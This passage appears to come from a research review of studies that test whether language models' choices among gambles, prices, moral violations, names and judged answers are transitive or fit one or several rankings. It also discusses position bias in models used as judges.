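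They also say that the models violate transitivity far more often than people do on these gambles, but the two were judged by different standards. Researchers allow for sampling error when they test people, whereas the 2026 analysis counted any breach of a limit, however slight. With the same zero tolerance, 31 of the 54 human data sets would fail the mixture test, compared with about one in nine for the models. That standard would be unfair to the students, because with 20 choices per pair someone can exceed the limit by chance. The 2025 experiment, which also sampled 20 answers per pair, gives a better comparison, and it found about equal rates for models and people.

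Models may also have read about these experiments, and a model that reproduced Tversky's published pattern from memory would look as if it followed the rule. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that a report of a human bias can be enough to induce it. Its prompt described two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The models then copied the bias in their own choices. Still, memory of Tversky's results doesn't seem to cause the cycles in the Llama models. Of his three gamble sets, the one in the table produced the pattern most often in people (13 of 36 students in a follow-up session), but it accounted for only one of the 11 violations found in 2025. New gambles with the same structure would test for memory more directly.

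### What happens when a model sees its earlier choices

The 2026 experiment also tested something close to Goldstein's reply to the money pump, which is that a model can keep its later choices consistent with its earlier ones. Twelve models answered each question either with no history or with a record of their ten most recent choices. The experimenters repeated the second condition with ten different question orders.

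The record made the models less consistent. Average passes on the weak test fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and all 12 models got worse. Passes on the mixture test fell from 26.4 to 16.7. The results also depended heavily on the order of the questions. The base version of Llama 2 13B passed the mixture test in all 30 combinations under one order and in none under another. Models often failed to repeat a choice even when the previous question had offered the same pair with its gambles swapped.

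So the ability to look back doesn't guarantee that a model will act as a resolute chooser. These were fairly small open-weight models, though, and nobody told them to be consistent. A stronger model might make better use of its history, but the experimenters left out closed models such as GPT-5 because providers change them without notice and don't give reliable access to their probabilities.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

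A model's choices can also contradict the prices it sets. For example, a model might choose an 80% chance of $4 over a 20% chance of $16, which has the same expected value of $3.20, but give a selling price of $3 for the first gamble and $5 for the second. Psychologists call this a preference reversal and have observed it in people since the 1970s. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), participants mostly chose the low-risk lottery of a pair but on average put a higher value on the high-risk one. With delayed payments, they likewise chose the earlier payment but valued the later one more.

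If the prices are accurate, a preference reversal implies a cycle. A model that values the safer gamble at $3 and the riskier one at $5 should prefer the riskier gamble to $4 in cash and $4 in cash to the safer gamble, yet it chooses the safer gamble over the riskier one. An agent that acted on all these answers would swap the riskier gamble for the safer one, sell that for $3, and then pay $5 to get the riskier gamble back.

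A preregistered experiment looked for this pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles and asked for the choice and for each price in separate sessions. If c is the share of answers that choose the safer gamble, and v is the probability that the model prices that gamble higher, then the two kinds of answer disagree at a rate of

c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v.

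The first term is the classic reversal, and the second is its opposite. At the lowest reasoning settings the rate averaged 48.4%, which means little by itself because coin flips would give 50%. The difference between the two terms is more informative. It equals c − v, which is zero on average if choices and prices favour the safer gamble equally often. The classic reversal accounted for 38.9 points and its opposite for 9.5, so the models chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. At the highest reasoning settings the rate fell to 30.7% and the difference to about 20 points. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles.

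This doesn't prove that the models' choices are intransitive, because a question about a price in dollars may draw attention to the dollar prize, while a direct choice may draw attention to the chance of winning. In that case, the prices would poorly predict the model's choices, and the cycle might vanish if $4 in cash were one of the options it could choose. The experiment did not include that choice. It does show that a developer can't assume that a model's prices and choices reflect the same ranking.

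### Testing whether prices add up

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one set of dollar values could account for a model's answers about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each prompt described a person's preferences, so the answers are estimates of what that person would pay, not the model's own preferences. Some software uses such estimates to choose on a user's behalf.

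In one kind of question, the model had to estimate the most the person would pay for an item. In another, it was given two offers with listed prices and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that someone would pay up to $400 for flight X, listed at $220, and up to $500 for flight Y, listed at $360. The person would gain $180 by buying X and $140 by buying Y, so the model should also estimate that Y would have to be $40 cheaper to make them indifferent.

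The comparisons should also agree with one another. If moving from offer A to offer M is worth $30, and moving from M to B is worth $20, then moving from A to B should be worth $50. Equivalently, the gains around any closed loop must add up to zero. A preference cycle always fails this condition because every step around it is a gain. The test is stricter than transitivity, because a model can rank offers without any cycle and still give dollar amounts that don't add up.

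Ford and colleagues asked each of six models 300 questions, 15 times each, and found the values that best fitted the average answers. Every model failed the overall test. The table gives the typical remaining error, as a share of the listed prices, and the results of 48 checks of stated prices against direct comparisons. A check counts as a disagreement if the gap is statistically significant, and as an opposite choice if the two methods clearly favour different offers.

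| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Disagreements (of 48) | Opposite choices (of 48) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

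The number of disagreements is a poor guide to their size. Qwen has the fewest disagreements but the largest errors for hotels, probably because its answers vary more, which makes a real gap harder to detect. The hotel questions also had a different structure from the others, so their higher errors don't show that hotels are harder for models to price.

Direct comparisons agreed with one another better than they agreed with stated prices. When Ford and colleagues checked a direct comparison against the sum of two smaller steps, the two clearly favoured different offers in at most 4 of 96 cases for any model. In a small further test, splitting the same change into 8 or 16 steps instead of two gave larger errors. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from asking different kinds of question, as in preference reversals, and much less from cycles among the offers.

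The test assumes a dollar is worth the same to a person whatever they buy, which excludes cases where the person has a tight budget. It also has no human baseline. People contradict themselves about prices too, and Ford and colleagues say the useful question for a designer is whether models do so more than the people they stand in for.

### Beyond money

Results for gambles and prices don't carry over easily to choices between values, which have no expected value to calculate. A model that ranks gambles consistently may still have no stable ranking of loyalty, fairness and care. When Wasson and colleagues applied the same approach to pairs of moral violations, only 36 of their 60 sets of choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity and only 13 fitted a mixture of orderings. On the gambles, the 20 open-weight models passed about three quarters of the weak tests and nearly nine in ten of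 the mixture tests. Part of the drop comes from the design. Seven moral principles form 35 triads, any of which can fail, while five gambles form only ten. Wasson and colleagues also tested each order separately instead of averaging.

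## Large sets of paired questions about values and outcomes

A model can rank gambles by multiplying probabilities by payoffs, but it can't calculate whether a boy who throws rocks at cows has done worse than a student who copies in an exam. Any ranking behind its choices between such options must come from its training. Researchers disagree about whether models have such a ranking. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found that models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. Chawla and colleagues found that, in nearly every case they tested, one ranking with random error could not explain the inconsistencies in a model's choices. They propose that a model switches between several rankings, but Wasson and colleagues found little sign of such switching.

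### A utility for every outcome

Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes to a model and asked which it preferred. Wang and colleagues, who built on this work, give the examples of receiving a kayak and a 10% decline in global poverty rates. The answers have no consequences, so they are stated preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues then fitted the answers with a Thurstone model, which gives each outcome one score, or utility. The Thurstone model predicts that the language model picks the outcome with the higher utility 84% of the time when the two utilities differ by one standard deviation of the noise in their difference, and 98% of the time when they differ by two.

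Such utilities can't form a cycle, so Mazeika and colleagues measured coherence separately, as the probability that a randomly chosen triad is cyclic. Cycles were rarer in models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. These models also had stronger preferences, meaning their choice probabilities were further from 50%.

These two trends may be the same. If each pair gets a single answer, a model that follows a ranking 70% of the time on every pair produces cycles in 21% of its triads, while one that follows it 95% of the time does so in less than 5%. The ranking is the same in both cases, and only the model's decisiveness differs. Fewer cycles in a more capable model could therefore mean that it has acquired a ranking, or that weaker models have the same ranking but follow it less consistently.

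### Cycles and capability in 20 models

Wang and colleagues looked for the same trend when models had to carry out the tasks they picked. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, because many of the 20 models score near the top of MMLU. Index scores ranged from 12 for Llama 3.1 8B to 57 for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

One experiment used 200 questions in the style of Quora, 20 in each of ten categories such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. The experimenters compared each question only with the same-numbered question in each other category, which gave 20 separate groups of ten questions, with 900 pairs and 2,400 triads in total. A second experiment did the same with 180 professional tasks from nine industries, taken from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

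On the Quora questions, the logarithm of the cycle probability fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67, so capability accounts for a little under half of the variation between models. The result is similar for six other measures, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.82. One of these measures is the model's release date (−0.69), so capability can't be separated from whatever else has changed in newer models.

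Position bias makes the cycle counts harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues corrected for it when estimating preference strength, but not when counting cycles. They randomised the order of the two options, so a model that always picks the first option is choosing between tasks at random, and about 25% of its triads will be cyclic. Llama 3.3 70B almost always picked the first option on the professional tasks, with odds of 257 to 1.

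Wang and colleagues left out every model that would pick a favoured position at least 76% of the time when two options were equally attractive. On the Quora questions, the correlation across the remaining 14 models weakened to −0.60. The rank correlation, which depends less on extreme cases, weakened from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer statistically significant. On the professional tasks, the correlation across the remaining 13 models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

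Wang and colleagues nevertheless prefer the unfiltered figures, because a model with cyclic choices is incoherent whatever the cause. This is a good reason if the worry is exploitation, since a counterparty can choose the order of its offers, but a weaker one if the question is whether models have coherent values. A model that always picks the first task listed has shown no preference among the tasks, and removing its position bias could remove its cycles without changing what it values.

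The six highest-scoring models could also all reason before answering, and models that did so had much smaller position biases. Reasoning may therefore explain some of the apparent effect of capability.

Other experiments only partly support the trend. In Google's Gemma family, the newer and larger Gemma 4 31B was more consistent than Gemma 3 12B on all four topics that Chawla and colleagues used. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the newer model was more consistent about jokes and city populations but less consistent about the Moral Machine dilemmas. In the gamble experiments of Song and colleagues, larger Llama 2 base models produced cycles more often.

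### A test that rejects one noisy ranking

Chawla and colleagues asked whether the inconsistencies in a model's answers could be random error around a single ranking. They tested seven open-weight models on 50 items from each of four topics: jokes, Moral Machine dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. They measured how far the choice probabilities fall short of strong stochastic transitivity, a condition that holds whenever choices come from a single set of scores with independent, equally large noise.

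For each triad, Chawla and colleagues label the items A, B and C in order of their average win rate against all the other items. The shortfall is

max{P(A over B), P(B over C)} − P(A over C),

or zero if this is negative. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 70% and A beats C 60%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. The test statistic is the average shortfall over all 19,600 triads.

Sampling error produces some shortfall even in a model with one perfectly stable set of scores. To estimate how much, Chawla and colleagues assumed that the probability of choosing one item over another depends only on the gap between the two items' average win rates and never falls as the gap grows. They fitted the best curve of this kind to each model's answers, without otherwise restricting its shape. They simulated 1,000 sets of answers from the curve, with the same number of comparisons for each pair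 as in the real data. In nearly all cases, the real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated ones.

Pooling answers from different prompts could have caused this inconsistency, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test, including the curve and the simulations, within each of the eight combinations of wording and presentation order. The real shortfall was larger than the average simulated one in every combination, for every model and topic they report, and each difference was significant at the 5% level. Prompt wording and presentation order therefore can't explain the inconsistency alone.

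A model with a single ranking can still fail the test if its judgement is less steady for some items than for others. Suppose a model values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0 on average, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 3 for A and 0.3 for B and C. It picks A over B 63% of the time, B over C 99% and A over C 75%. The majorities all fit the ranking A-B-C, but the shortfall is 24 points. Chawla and colleagues specify that they reject a single ranking with independent and identically distributed noise, so a model that knows some cities well and others vaguely could fail their test while having one ranking.

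### Recovering several rankings from the answers

Chawla and colleagues explain the failures with a mixture of orderings. They suggest that a model trained on text by millions of authors, and on feedback from many annotators, contains several sets of values, and that each answer draws on one of them. Their statistical model has up to five sets of scores. For each comparison, it picks set k with probability π(k). It then flips a fair coin with probability α(k), and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores in that set:

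P(A over B) = Σ π(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × F(w(k, A) − w(k, B))],

where the sum runs over the sets, w(k, A) is A's score in set k, and F is the logistic curve. The coin flip is there because language models often refuse to choose in hard cases or announce that they are picking at random.

The fitting procedure searches for the weights, scores and coin-flip rates that best account for how often each item beat each of the others. It starts from an assumption that favours few sets. Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of rankings, which is e raised to the power −Σ π(k) ln π(k). This equals 1 if one ranking has all the weight, and 5 if five rankings share it equally.

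Fitting the mixture to choices that people made in the original Moral Machine experiment gave three rankings with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, or an effective number of rankings of about 2.6. The most common ranking favors protecting children and pregnant women. The second favors protecting law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors and executives. For Gemma 4 31B, the procedure gave only one ranking, which resembles the most common human one.

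On factual topics, the recovered rankings look more like confusion than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th largest city in the United States, 41st among the 50 cities in its main ranking and third in two others, which together had 41% of the weight.

| Model | Moral Machine: excess shortfall | Moral Machine: effective rankings | City populations: excess shortfall | City populations: effective rankings |
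|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

The excess shortfall is the real shortfall minus the average simulated one, in percentage points. The table gives the median over the eight combinations of wording and order. All seven models were less consistent about the Moral Machine than about city populations. (The fit for Qwen 2.5 14B on the Moral Machine did not converge properly, so its effective number of rankings there is unreliable.)

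Chawla and colleagues tested whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise. They hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this until every pair had been hidden once. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single set of scores, and its advantage was largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine. This is good evidence that a single set of scores leaves out something systematic.

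There is weaker evidence that the missing element is a set of separate rankings. The procedure uses only the win rates for each pair, and other processes could produce the same rates. For example, a model might weigh different attributes in different comparisons, as Tversky's participants seem to have done. Chawla and colleagues did not compare the mixture with any statistical model that allows real cycles, so their results can't show that the underlying preferences are transitive. They acknowledge that no evidence beyond the choices has yet confirmed the recovered rankings, and suggest looking for traces of them in the models' written reasoning or internal activity.

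The number of rankings is also uncertain. In tests on artificial data, the procedure recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, and four of the 28 fits to language models gave an effective number of rankings above four.

The eight fits that found a single ranking are the hardest for the theory to explain, because the noise test rejected a single noisy ranking in those cases too. OLMo 3 7B's excess shortfall on half-lives was 7.7 points, among the five largest in the study, yet its effective number of rankings there was 1.0. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model without partial knowledge of half-lives falls back on one uninformative ranking. That might explain the single ranking but not the shortfall. Either OLMo's choices are more consistent for some isotopes than for others, or they contain cycles that a mixture of rankings can't capture.

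### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested mixtures more directly. They took seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of the concerns behind people's moral judgements: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. Each prompt described violations of two principles and asked which was morally worse. For example, a prompt might pair a boy who lays traps to kill stray cats with a US ambassador who jokes abroad about how stupid Americans are. With six levels of severity and two presentation orders, each of the five models made 12 sets of 21 choices.

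Besides the weak and mixture tests, they applied a high-certainty test to each set. To pass it, the model must follow one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.

| Sets passed | Weak test | High-certainty test | Mixture of orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (of 12) | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (of 12) | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| All five models (of 60) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

No model passed any test in all 12 sets. Grok 4.1 Fast's choices fitted a mixture of rankings in three sets, while Llama 4 Maverick's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices did not fit one in any set. Wasson and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that models sample from several rankings, and that a single ranking usually accounts for the choices that are transitive.

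Seven items can produce 2,097,152 patterns of majority choices, and only 5,040 of these are transitive. A model that settled every pair with a coin flip would therefore pass the weak test about 0.24% of the time. The 36 passes, a rate of 60%, mean that the choices have a great deal of structure, although it is incomplete.

The order of the principles was also partly stable. Violations of physical care came first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings, and authority and loyalty were the bottom two in 20. But human raters had judged the violations of physical care in the prompts to be worse than those of loyalty at every level, so the models may have been ranking particular acts without holding any general view about the principles.

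Some rankings changed almost completely when Wasson and colleagues swapped the order of the two situations in each prompt. In one order, Grok ranked a woman swerving her car to run over a squirrel as the worst of seven acts. In the other order, it ranked the same act sixth worst.

Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, which hid these reversals. Four of the five models then passed both the weak test and the mixture test, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. The exception was Llama 4, whose averaged choices contained 11 cyclic triads out of 35, slightly more than coin flips would produce on average. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets.

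### Why the two studies disagree about mixtures

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies test mixtures differently. Wasson and colleagues asked whether a mixture could reproduce every choice probability, within a small tolerance whose value their preprint leaves blank. Chawla and colleagues asked whether a mixture predicted better than a single set of scores, which it can do without describing the choices correctly.

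The model in the earlier example picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%. Given the first two figures, a mixture can go no lower than 80% for the last pair, while a single set of Bradley–Terry scores predicts about 99%. The mixture is much closer to the real figure, so it would fit better than the single set of scores, but Wasson and colleagues would still reject the mixture.

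Pooling probably also explains part of the difference. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers pooled over four wordings and two presentation orders, which makes a mixture easier to fit. They controlled for wording and order when testing for a single noisy ranking, but did not refit the mixtures within each combination of wording and order. Some of the rankings they recovered might therefore be specific to a particular wording or order. If so, the model would not be switching between rankings at random, and someone who always used the same prompt would see only one of them.

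The two studies had no models in common and collected answers differently. Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off and read probabilities from the first token. Chawla and colleagues sampled complete replies, and several of their models reasoned first. A model that reasons might reach a different ranking depending on which consideration it writes down first, so its answers would look like a mixture of rankings. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B, which doesn't reason before answering, had more than one effective ranking in all four topics.

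The number of items doesn't explain why the results differ. A mixture has to satisfy far more conditions with 50 items than with seven, so an exact fit should have been harder to find in the 50-item data of Chawla and colleagues. The kind of item may matter, since choosing whom a car should hit is a different task from judging which act is worse, but neither study varied the kind of item while keeping the method fixed.

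The two studies' results are more alike than their conclusions suggest. At least 23 of the 60 sets in the moral-values study had a consistent majority ranking but fitted no mixture, probably because A beat C too rarely, given how often A beat B and B beat C. Any triad that breaks the triangle inequality in this way also breaks strong stochastic transitivity, the failure Chawla and colleagues found. In both studies, many models seem to have a usable ranking but don't choose more decisively between items that are further apart in it.

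Existing data could settle the rest. Wasson and colleagues have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so anyone can check whether a mixture of a few rankings predicts them better than one ranking does. Testing the triangle inequality on the answers Chawla and colleagues collected, within a single wording and order, would be just as useful.

### Fifty ways to ask the same question

Wasson and colleagues used one wording, and Chawla and colleagues used four. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used 50, which they got by having a language model paraphrase "Which of these two names do you prefer?" They applied every wording to baby names, names of fictional cities, and numbers below 1,000. These choices have no right answer and little moral weight, so they show how a model chooses when it has almost no basis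 for a preference.

Blumer and colleagues measured consistency by the share of answers that contradict the best-fitting ranking. This share cannot exceed 50%, because any answer that contradicts a ranking agrees with its reverse, so either the ranking or its reverse fits at least half the answers. They asked about every pair in both orders and counted the two answers separately, so a model that always picked the first option would score exactly 50%.

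For numbers, the share of contradictory answers ranged from 0.2% to a third depending only on how the question was worded. Answers were most consistent when the model was asked which number it would put first, and among the least consistent when it was asked which number it personally fancied. For names, the range was 10% to 28%, except with one wording that made the model choose almost entirely by alphabetical order.

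The one-third figure doesn't mean that a third of triads are cyclic. If a model gives opposite answers when the order of a pair changes, one of the two answers must contradict any ranking. Opposite answers on two thirds of the pairs would therefore produce the one-third figure, even if all the other answers fitted a ranking. Random variation between samples also adds to the total.

The 0.2% figure doesn't show a coherent preference either. A model that reads "put first" as an instruction to sort can answer every question from the order of the numbers. Its choices would be almost perfectly transitive without showing which numbers it likes. High consistency is evidence of a preference only if the model could not have read the question as a request for something easier.

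Combining answers from different wordings can make a model look more or less consistent. When Blumer and colleagues took the majority answer across the 50 wordings for each comparison, the share of contradictory answers for names fell to 7%, below the 10% to 28% for individual wordings. For numbers, the share was 17%, far higher than with the best single wording. Taking the majority reduces random error, but the model may have treated some wordings as different questions, and combining different rankings by majority can produce cycles.

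Some preferences persisted when the wording changed. Across all 50 versions, five models picked the larger of two numbers 70% to 79% of the time. They also tended to favour names popular among babies born in 2020, and most leaned towards names with soft sounds like those in "bouba". A model can therefore have clear general tendencies even when no ranking fits all its choices.

The effect of wording varied by model. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in which number won. For Gemini 3 Flash, it accounted for less than 4%, which Blumer and colleagues could not distinguish from sampling noise.

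### How a model can be both mostly transitive and significantly intransitive

A model can be mostly transitive, meaning that most of its choices fit a ranking, and still be significantly intransitive, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain the choices that don't fit.

Suppose a model ranks 50 items and follows its ranking, except that it prefers the 11th item to the 1st. Nine of the 19,600 triads are then cyclic (0.05%), one for each item ranked between those two. If the question is repeated 40 times and the model picks the 11th item 38 times, its preferences are almost certainly intransitive, even though 99.95% of the triads are transitive. A model with no preference between the two items would pick the 11th at least that often less than one time in a billion.

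In a nearly as extreme case from the data, Qwen 3.6 35B's answers about city populations had an excess shortfall of only 0.02 percentage points, yet it was statistically significant. With thousands of answers, a test can detect deviations too small to matter to users. A deviation this small might even come from the test itself, because its assumption that choices depend on the gap between average win rates is only an approximation.

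The same model can also be coherent by one measure and incoherent by another. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, B beats C 97% and A beats C 95%. The majority preferences contain no cycle. If an experimenter asks about each pair once, the three answers form a cycle about 5% of the time, a fifth of the rate for coin flips. This model is fairly coherent by the measure that Mazeika and colleagues used, but by the measure that Chawla and colleagues used, it falls four points short of strong stochastic transitivity. Enough repeated questions would make that shortfall statistically significant.

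Pass-or-fail tests make exceptions look even more important. With seven items, a model that reverses one pair two places apart in its ranking has one cyclic triad out of 35, so it fails the weak test even though more than 97% of its triads are transitive. The mixture test can reject a model with no cycles. GPT-5.2 followed one ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in six sets, but only five of its sets fitted a mixture, so at least one of those six failed. This can happen when a model picks A over B and B over C 99% of the time each but A over C only 90% of the time, since a mixture would require at least 98%.

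A ranking that fits most choices is enough to predict what a model will usually favour, but someone who relies on a particular comparison or worries about a money pump needs to know where the exceptions are. These exceptions can cluster around a few items. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers about city populations, for example, triads that included Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity more than twice as often as the average triad.

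## Language models as judges and rankers

An LLM judge is a language model used to decide which of two texts or candidates is better. Developers use these judges to compare chatbots and produce training data, and researchers have tested them on ranking job applicants, hospital patients and people who need housing. If the judge's verdicts contain a cycle, the user has to break it to get a ranking, and who comes first depends on how they break it.

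*Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) reports an early test in which five models compared pairs of answer options to exam questions. The models scored 89 to 97 out of 100 for transitivity, against 59 for random answers, but they often changed their choice when the two options swapped places.

### How AlpacaEval ranks models

Xu and colleagues studied judges in much more detail, using AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that range from information searches to coding problems. For each instruction, the judge compares the tested model's answer with that of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. The leaderboard ranks models by their average win rate against this baseline. This ranking relies on the assumption that a higher-ranked model would also beat a lower-ranked one in a direct comparison.

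To test this assumption, Xu and colleagues took existing answers from 20 models and had a judge compare them directly. The judge was either GPT-4-Turbo or the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now several generations old. The researchers asked about every pair twice in each order, calculated each preference from the probabilities of the two possible answer tokens, and averaged the four results.

Their hard measure is the share of instructions on which the averaged preferences among three models' answers break transitivity. A preference between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. Each pair has three possible outcomes, so a triad has 27 possible patterns. Fourteen of these break transitivity, but only two are preference cycles, and the other 12 include a tie.

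Some of those 12 patterns are harmless. Suppose the judge prefers A to B with probability 52%, B to C with 52%, and A to C with 54%. These figures fit a Bradley–Terry model almost exactly, and the two small margins add up to the larger one. The hard measure still counts a violation, because it treats the first two preferences as ties and the third as a win.

The soft measure uses the Bradley–Terry rule that log-odds add up:

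log-odds(A over C) = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C).

For example, GPT-4-Turbo's answers won 50% of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. For each instruction, Xu and colleagues predicted each of the three preferences from the other two and averaged the gaps between prediction and observation. They measured each gap with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when prediction and observation match.

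### Near-ties and real cycles

The table shows the share of instructions with a violation, first with near-ties counted as ties and then without the tie band. In the second case, almost all the violations are real cycles.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, tie band | GPT-4-Turbo, no tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, tie band | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no tie band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Qwen 1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (two wide gaps) | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
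| GPT-4o, Qwen 1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (wide, then narrow) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi 34B, Qwen 1.5 72B, Mistral 7B (narrow, then wide) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (two narrow gaps) | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the weaker judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, is less transitive holds only if near-ties count. Without the tie band, the four rows contain 43 violations for GPT-4-Turbo and 42 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, out of 3,220 triads each. GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly chose by position, so averaging the two orders left its preference close to 50% on many pairs.

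If those slight leanings had been random, about a quarter of GPT-3.5-Turbo's triads would have been cyclic. The rate was 2% or less, so the leanings followed some ordering. Xu and colleagues suspect this ordering came from other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer answers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would never produce a cycle, but it would be a poor judge, so transitive verdicts are weak evidence of good judgement.

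GPT-3.5-Turbo also does much worse on the soft measure, scoring about 0.26 against 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo. But the formula computes the divergence before averaging over presentation orders, so position bias can raise the score. For example, if a judge gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, and A is listed before B and both are listed before C, then A and B do equally well against C. The rule therefore predicts 50% for A against B, but the judge gives A 95%.

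The effect of closeness in quality is easier to trust because it appears with and without the tie band. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 2 of the 805 instructions when the three models were far apart in quality and on 23 when they were close. Across all groups of three from the 20 models, both measures were highest when the models had nearly equal win rates on AlpacaEval.

### Position bias as a source of cycles

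Position bias alone can produce a cycle. Suppose a company asks a model to compare three applicants in pairs, and lists Ana before Ben, Ben before Carla, and Carla before Ana. A model that always picks the first name chooses Ana over Ben, Ben over Carla, and Carla over Ana.

For the three closely matched models, GPT-4-Turbo's choice of winner stayed the same in both answer orders for all three pairs on only 217 of the 805 instructions. One of those 217 instructions produced a cycle, compared with 22 of the other 588. Xu and colleagues argue that cycles without order effects must come from the judge's own criteria, which may work like rock-paper-scissors when answers are close in quality. For these three models, the only evidence for that argument is the one cycle among the 217 instructions.

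The comparison doesn't prove that position bias caused the other 22 cycles either, because order matters most when two answers are about equally good, which is also when cycles are most likely.

Asking for each comparison in both orders and averaging the results reduced GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. The reduction was smallest for the closely matched models. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, violations increased slightly because many of the averages fell within the range counted as a tie.

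Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2026), in *Fragile preferences*, measured position bias in two other kinds of choice. They gave three models pairs of résumés for four occupations, and nine models pairs of wall colours for a child's room. Each pair came from one of four quality tiers. The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. When choosing between two applicants of the same gender at a temperature of 0, GPT-4o-mini picked the one in its favoured position 93.6% of the time.

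When position bias depends on the quality of the options, its strength is likely to vary from pair to pair in a list that contains both strong and weak candidates. Averaging over the two orders can then create a cycle. Yin and colleagues measured position bias only between options from the same tier and did not count cycles, so their results can't show how often averaging creates them.

### Fragile preferences

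A model that picks whichever option comes first may be indifferent between the two, or it may have a preference that its bias toward the first position overrides. Yin and colleagues call such a preference fragile. They first present the options in both orders at a temperature of 0. If the model picks the same option both times, its preference is robust. If its choice flips, they repeat the question many times in both orders at a temperature of 1. Picking one option clearly more than half the time shows a fragile preference, while an even split suggests indifference.

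They illustrate this with a model that values option A at 5 and option B at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. Without noise, the model always picks the first option. If noise spread evenly between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, the model picks A 62.5% of the time when A comes first, and B 87.5% of the time when B comes first. Across both orders, B wins 62.5% of comparisons, which reveals the model's preference for B.

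The researchers found a significant preference in eight of the 12 colour pairs they tested this way, and similar results for résumés, so an order effect isn't always harmless tie-breaking. The figures don't show how common fragile preferences are, because the researchers had chosen pairs in which the order flipped the choice.

Yin and colleagues say that order effects lead models to choose inferior options. "Inferior" here means the option that the model picks less often when order is balanced, and an order bias can override only a preference weaker than the bias. In the example, the model gives up 0.1 on a scale where the options are worth about 5, but the loss can be larger. In one pair, the model was 1.5 times as likely to choose one résumé as the other, yet at a temperature of 0 its choice depended on the order.

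Fragile preferences also limit what averaging can do. At a temperature of 0, each option wins once, so the average is a tie and the ranking software has to break it arbitrarily. Breaking ties at random for all three pairs of three options produces a cycle a quarter of the time, even if the model has a consistent underlying ranking.

### Six prompts for the judge

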